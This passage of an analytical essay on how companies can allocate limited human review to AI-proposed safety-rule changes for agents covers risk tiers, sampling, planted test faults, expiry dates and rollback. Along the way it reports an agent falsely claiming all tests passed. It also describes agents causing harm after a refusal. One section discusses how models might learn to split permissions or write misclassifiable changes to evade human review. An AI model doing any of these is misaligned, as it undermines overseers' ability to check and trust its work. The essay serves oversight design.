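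A rule reviewer is in a similar position. If a bad exception destroys a database, the log will record who approved it and when. It probably won't record that the reviewer had 80 changes to read that week, or that the exception appeared as a "tightening" in the model's summary. The log would be fairer if it also included what the reviewer saw, how long they had and who set the workload.

### Why keep the requirement?

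The best reason to keep a person involved is to fix decisions that have harmed someone, rather than to catch errors in advance. The customer whose account the bank froze on Thursday needs somebody who can listen and unfreeze it. UK law gives people the right to contest a significant automated decision and to obtain human intervention. Handling a complaint is also easier than approving a rule, because the customer has already pointed out what may be wrong. Complaints help only when people know that a decision has harmed them, so they do much less to correct rules that allow too much.

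Responsibility is another reason, though it shouldn't rest on the person who signed. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which can change staffing, deadlines and software in ways a reviewer can't. Singapore's framework describes how the professional services firm PwC divides the work for a system that drafts reports. One person is responsible for ensuring that the use is appropriate and properly overseen, the technical team monitors changes to the models, and specialists check the drafts. A company could divide responsibility for safety rules similarly, making the reviewer responsible for reading the rule but not for a faulty condition in code they never saw.

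People also need the power to stop a system. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or something similar, and Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act. An overseer can use this power without understanding every rule if they can see that something has gone wrong. It is most useful against harm that builds up, such as an agent wrongly freezing hundreds of accounts over an afternoon. It would not have saved Guillemot's home directory, because a deletion may finish before anyone can stop it.

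## Where should limited human attention go?

The two reviewers in the earlier example can't read all 200 weekly rule changes properly in their 40 hours, but they don't have to treat all changes alike. A corrected typo in an error message needs much less attention than the temporary-file exception. A rough way to compare uses of their time is:

harm prevented per hour = (chance the change is faulty × harm if it is × chance the reader notices) ÷ hours spent reading

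Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but even rough guesses are enough to justify sorting the changes before reading them.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

Products for coding agents already sort single actions this way. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists one product's recommended settings as of October. The settings block permanent deletion, require a person's approval before the agent changes a production system, and allow the agent to read files or move them to the trash. Moving a file to the trash and permanently deleting it look much the same to the agent, but the user can recover only the trashed file.

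*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar choices by Claude Code users. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands that delete whole folders. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they are better evidence of which actions users choose to block or check than of how well those choices work.

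It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. Sufi re-rated 148 tools with AI help, agreeing with the original class for only 75 and choosing a more severe one for 67. The ratings differed partly because of uncertainty over whether outsiders might already have seen a change and who could repair it. This is a weak test of agreement because Sufi approved most of the new ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. Still, a company probably shouldn't let one person or model assign the classes unchecked.

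*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a formula to decide which AI-proposed repairs can run without a person's review during an outage. "Blast radius" means how much of the system a repair could affect:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposed repairs) × (1 − ease of undoing)

By default, a repair runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6. The score depends on how easy the repair is to undo and on its blast radius relative to the largest proposal in the queue. Ease of undoing is 0.9 for restoring an earlier configuration and 0.1 for a restart. Suppose blast radius is the number of servers affected, and the largest proposal is a restart of 40 servers. The restart scores 0.1, so a person reviews it. If the AI system then adds a proposal that would affect 400 servers, the restart's score rises to 0.91 and it runs without review,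 although it is as dangerous as before. A company that sorts rule changes should therefore measure possible harm on a fixed scale, not relative to other proposals in the queue.

Some permissions are too dangerous to grant. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and rollback are insufficient when a harm is irreversible and greater than a firm will accept. In such cases, the firm must deny the agent the relevant permission or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. This also saves reviewers from repeatedly judging small variations of a permission that no agent should have.

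### Loosening and tightening

A change that lets an agent do more is usually riskier than one that lets it do less, because people soon complain about a bad restriction but may not notice a bad permission until it has done damage.

Restrictions are also easier to assess in advance. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine what a company can learn from its logs about a rule change before it takes effect. If a stricter rule would only have ended some recorded runs early, the log already contains everything the agent did up to that point. A looser rule lets the agent continue where the old one stopped it, so the log has no record of what it would have done next.

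Software such as Cedar Analysis can often identify the loosenings, so the company needn't trust a model's label of "tightening" for its own change. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a tool that similarly compares policies for access to AWS services. If a policy allows more than a reference version, the tool posts a comment on the pull request before anyone merges it. A change that allows some new requests and blocks some old ones should count as a loosening.

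However, some tightenings make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an agent saves a copy of every file before editing it, and a model proposes this rule:

block if the agent writes outside the project folder

Such a comparison would label this change a tightening. But if the copies go into a backup folder outside the project, the agent can no longer save them, so a bad edit that would have been easy to reverse becomes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi's design treats an edit as irreversible if the agent can't save a copy first, and it withheld the edit every time they tested this. An agent without that safeguard would keep editing.

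A restriction can also change what the agent does next. Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that refused risky commands but let the agent try again. An estimate from the logs, which assumed that each refusal ended the run, was that 24.5% of runs would cause harm with the first gate and 10.0% with the second. In live tests the figures were 28.8% and 16.5%, because some agents did harm after a refusal. A company willing to accept harm in 25% of runs would have wrongly approved the first gate based on that estimate. Both gates still helped, since about 34% of runs caused harm without one.

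Restrictions sometimes make an agent's work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported that all tests had passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. The rules were written instructions, not enforced constraints, but the result is a good reason to check whether an agent can still do its job after a restriction is added.

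Reviewers should read every change that loosens a safety rule, as well as any change that tightens one if it affects a backup, an alert, a monitor or the agent's ability to ask for help.

### Approving the source of the changes

The most detailed published results on risk tiers come from Meta, where AI has greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that merges some code changes without a human reviewer. It had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The checks depend on where a change comes from:

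- **Fixed software** that makes the same mechanical edit in many places can get approval once, after which its edits skip individual AI review.
- **A language model's edits** must each pass fixed checks, a risk score and an AI reviewer.
- **A "runbook"**, which is a reusable prompt for one kind of task, also needs a clean record. Over the previous 60 days, its edits must have caused no production incidents and few reversals or human rejections.

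Meta limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day. It also delays approved changes from automated sources, so a person has time to reject them.

Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these figures aren't causal estimates. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. If they were right, human review would have added little for these changes, although that is hard to judge fairly in hindsight.

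A model that writes safety rules shouldn't get Meta's most lenient treatment, because its output can differ each time. AutoSpec is a better candidate because no language model writes its edits. But those edits depend on labelled records, so a company would need to review its approval of AutoSpec whenever the source of the labels changed.

Reviewers can also approve a plan that covers several related changes. They may read a plan more closely than individual changes, as Claude Code users seem to, since they reject 39% of plans. For example, a plan might let agents clean up one folder per session, and software would check that every rule change stays within that limit.

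Salesforce has tried something similar with large code changes. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that the company's code volume grew by about 30% while the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce's review tool now groups related edits by purpose and points people to the riskier parts. This is a sensible response, but the paper gives no figures on whether reviewers now catch more faults.

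### Sampling the rest

Suppose 20 of the week's 200 changes loosen permissions. The reviewers spend 45 minutes on each, or 15 hours in total. They then choose 30 of the other 180 at random and spend 20 minutes on each, which takes another 10 hours.

If 9 of the 180 are faulty and the reviewers have a catch rate of c:

chance of noticing at least one fault ≈ 1 − (1 − c × 30/180)⁹

| Catch rate | Chance of noticing at least one | Average number caught, out of 9 |
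|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.75 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 19% | 0.2 |

The top row also shows the chance that the sample contains a faulty change. Sampling helps little if reviewers miss most faults. Reviewers with a catch rate of 13.6% would have only a 73% chance of noticing a fault even if they spent 60 hours reading all 180 changes. Reviewers who caught every fault would have a better chance after reading 30 changes.

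But even perfect reviewers would miss an average of 7.5 faulty changes, because those changes would not be in the sample. The sample is more useful as a warning that the rule-writing system has a problem. If the system keeps producing faults at this rate, reviewers who catch half of the faults they read have about a 96% chance of noticing at least one within four weeks. If they catch 13.6%, the chance is about 56%. The warning achieves very little unless reviewers who find a fault then look for similar ones among the changes they skipped.

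Reviewers have to choose changes at random, because if they pick the ones that look interesting, they can infer little about the rest from a clean result. Even a clean random sample doesn't prove that the rest are sound. If 15 of the 180 changes were faulty, reviewers who never missed a fault would still find none of them in about 6% of weeks.

### Planting faults as a routine

The company can't use the sampling formula properly until it knows its reviewers' catch rate. Airports measure their screeners' catch rate during normal work. Their software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum.

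*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. With about 100 images per person, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted faults can measure real performance.

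A company needs a more reliable score if it might affect someone's job. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and use this formula to estimate what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes roughly 170 images, about 1.7 times as many. At the 3% rate typical of airports, a reviewer who reads 25 rule changes a week would need over two and a half years to see 100 planted faults. Planting three a week would shorten that to about eight months but add an hour of reading a week. A handful of planted faults would still be enough to spot a reviewer who barely reads.

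Planted faults also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% to be visibly artificial or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they catch real faults. A company could take a genuine rule change and alter one condition, which should be harder to recognise than a bad rule written from scratch. Its software must then discard the planted change even if the reviewer approves it, or the faulty rule will take effect.

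The results can also help a company decide who reviews which rule changes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,482 screeners caught slightly more planted threats in a quiet room than at a noisy checkpoint. They caught fewer as a session went on, especially when they were busy. But these effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners. A company might therefore gain more by giving the riskiest rule changes to its best reviewers than by improving their working conditions.

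### A second reader

Two human reviewers can share blind spots, as AI reviewers do, so the second reviewer should work from the policy without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked on a task and another continued in the same workspace. Cases in which both agents broke the rules were four times as common as their separate rates would predict if the failures were independent. The experiment didn't test reviewers, but a second reviewer who starts from the first reviewer's notes may similarly repeat the same mistake.

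A second 45-minute reading of four changes takes three hours. The reviewers could instead use that time to sample nine more changes, which would raise their chance of noticing a fault from 54% to 64%, assuming a 50% catch rate. A second reading is probably worth more than the extra sampling for changes that could cause permanent damage, such as letting an agent delete customers' records, but not for ordinary changes.

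### Expiry dates and rollback

Reviewers will still approve some bad permissions, and an expiry date limits how long each one lasts. Without an expiry date, people may never look at a rule again. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents in code repositories. About 58% had no recorded revisions. About 74% had at most one, compared with 24% of files that control automated building and testing. Some of the agents' files may have been new or in no need of revision, but probably not all of them.

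Expiry suits permissions better than restrictions, because an agent that loses a permission by mistake has to stop and ask, while one that loses a restriction by mistake gains freedom that nobody approved. Software can also reduce the number of renewals. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer updates* describes a tool that finds unused permissions, which a company could let lapse without spending much time on them.

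Even so, renewals add to reviewers' work. If 20 new permissions take effect every week and reviewers renew half of those that expire, eventually 40 will expire every week. Longer terms for permissions that have caused no trouble would keep the workload manageable.

Rollback restores an earlier rule but doesn't undo what an agent did in the meantime. If the company withdraws the temporary-file exception, the deleted files stay deleted. Rollback can also destroy later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of files that someone had since edited, they lost the later edits every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. Likewise, if a company adds the temporary-file exception on Monday and the `shutil.rmtree` branch on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's version removes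 both. The company should instead withdraw only the exception and run the tests again.

### Spending the 40 hours

The reviewers' week might look like this:

| Task | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read changes that loosen permissions | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Read a random sample of the rest | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Read the hardest changes to undo a second time | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Read tightenings that affect a safeguard | 6 | 30 | 3 |
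| Read planted faults | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Decide whether to renew expiring permissions | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Follow up on faults | – | – | 2 |

Nearly three-quarters of the new changes would take effect without a person reading them, though automated checks and an AI reviewer could still examine them all. If people had to read every change, they would either read too quickly or let the queue grow. The exact hours matter less than the company's willingness to change them. For example, if reviewers miss most of the planted faults, the company should improve their reading before it enlarges the sample.

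### How the sorting can fail

**The company may misjudge the harm.** Meta's risk score can catch 60% of the code changes that cause production incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. *DRS-OSS* (2025) reports that an open-source tool ranked 86.4% of risky changes in its top 30%. Both do far better than chance but leave some dangerous changes in the lower tiers. Scores based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of harm. The random sample gives reviewers some chance of finding these cases, which is a good reason not to spend all 40 hours on the top tier.

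**Models may learn which changes escape human review.** Suppose a model's rules enter service faster when software marks them as low-risk. If the company trains or selects the model for speed, the model may start to split one large permission into several small ones, or write changes that the software misclassifies. This could happen without intent to deceive, because training or selection would reward whatever entered service fastest.

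The company should sort changes into tiers by what they allow, ignoring the author's description, and randomly sample from every tier. A person should also read any change to the sorting software. Meta takes a similar precaution by excluding runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that they can't alter its testing systems without human oversight.

**Rule changes that are harmless on their own may cause harm together.** One change might let a support agent read customers' records, and another might let it post to an outside website. Together, they could let the agent publish private data. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lists subtle interactions as one cause of severe incidents at a large technology company.

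Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with judging actions one at a time when they replayed records of attacks on agents. A simple rule that distinguished reading from writing would have required approval for 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also took into account what the agent had already read would have required approval for all 29, with only nine extra requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional catches depended on treating web pages as a possible source of exposure, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

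To review rule changes, the company can check the whole set of rules against a fixed limit each week, as well as comparing each change with the previous version. Otherwise, many small loosenings could add up to a permission that nobody would have approved in one step. This works less well when the agents belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between such agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If one company's rules let its agent send data to a partner, and the partner's rules let its agent publish what it receives, neither company's reviewers would see both rules.
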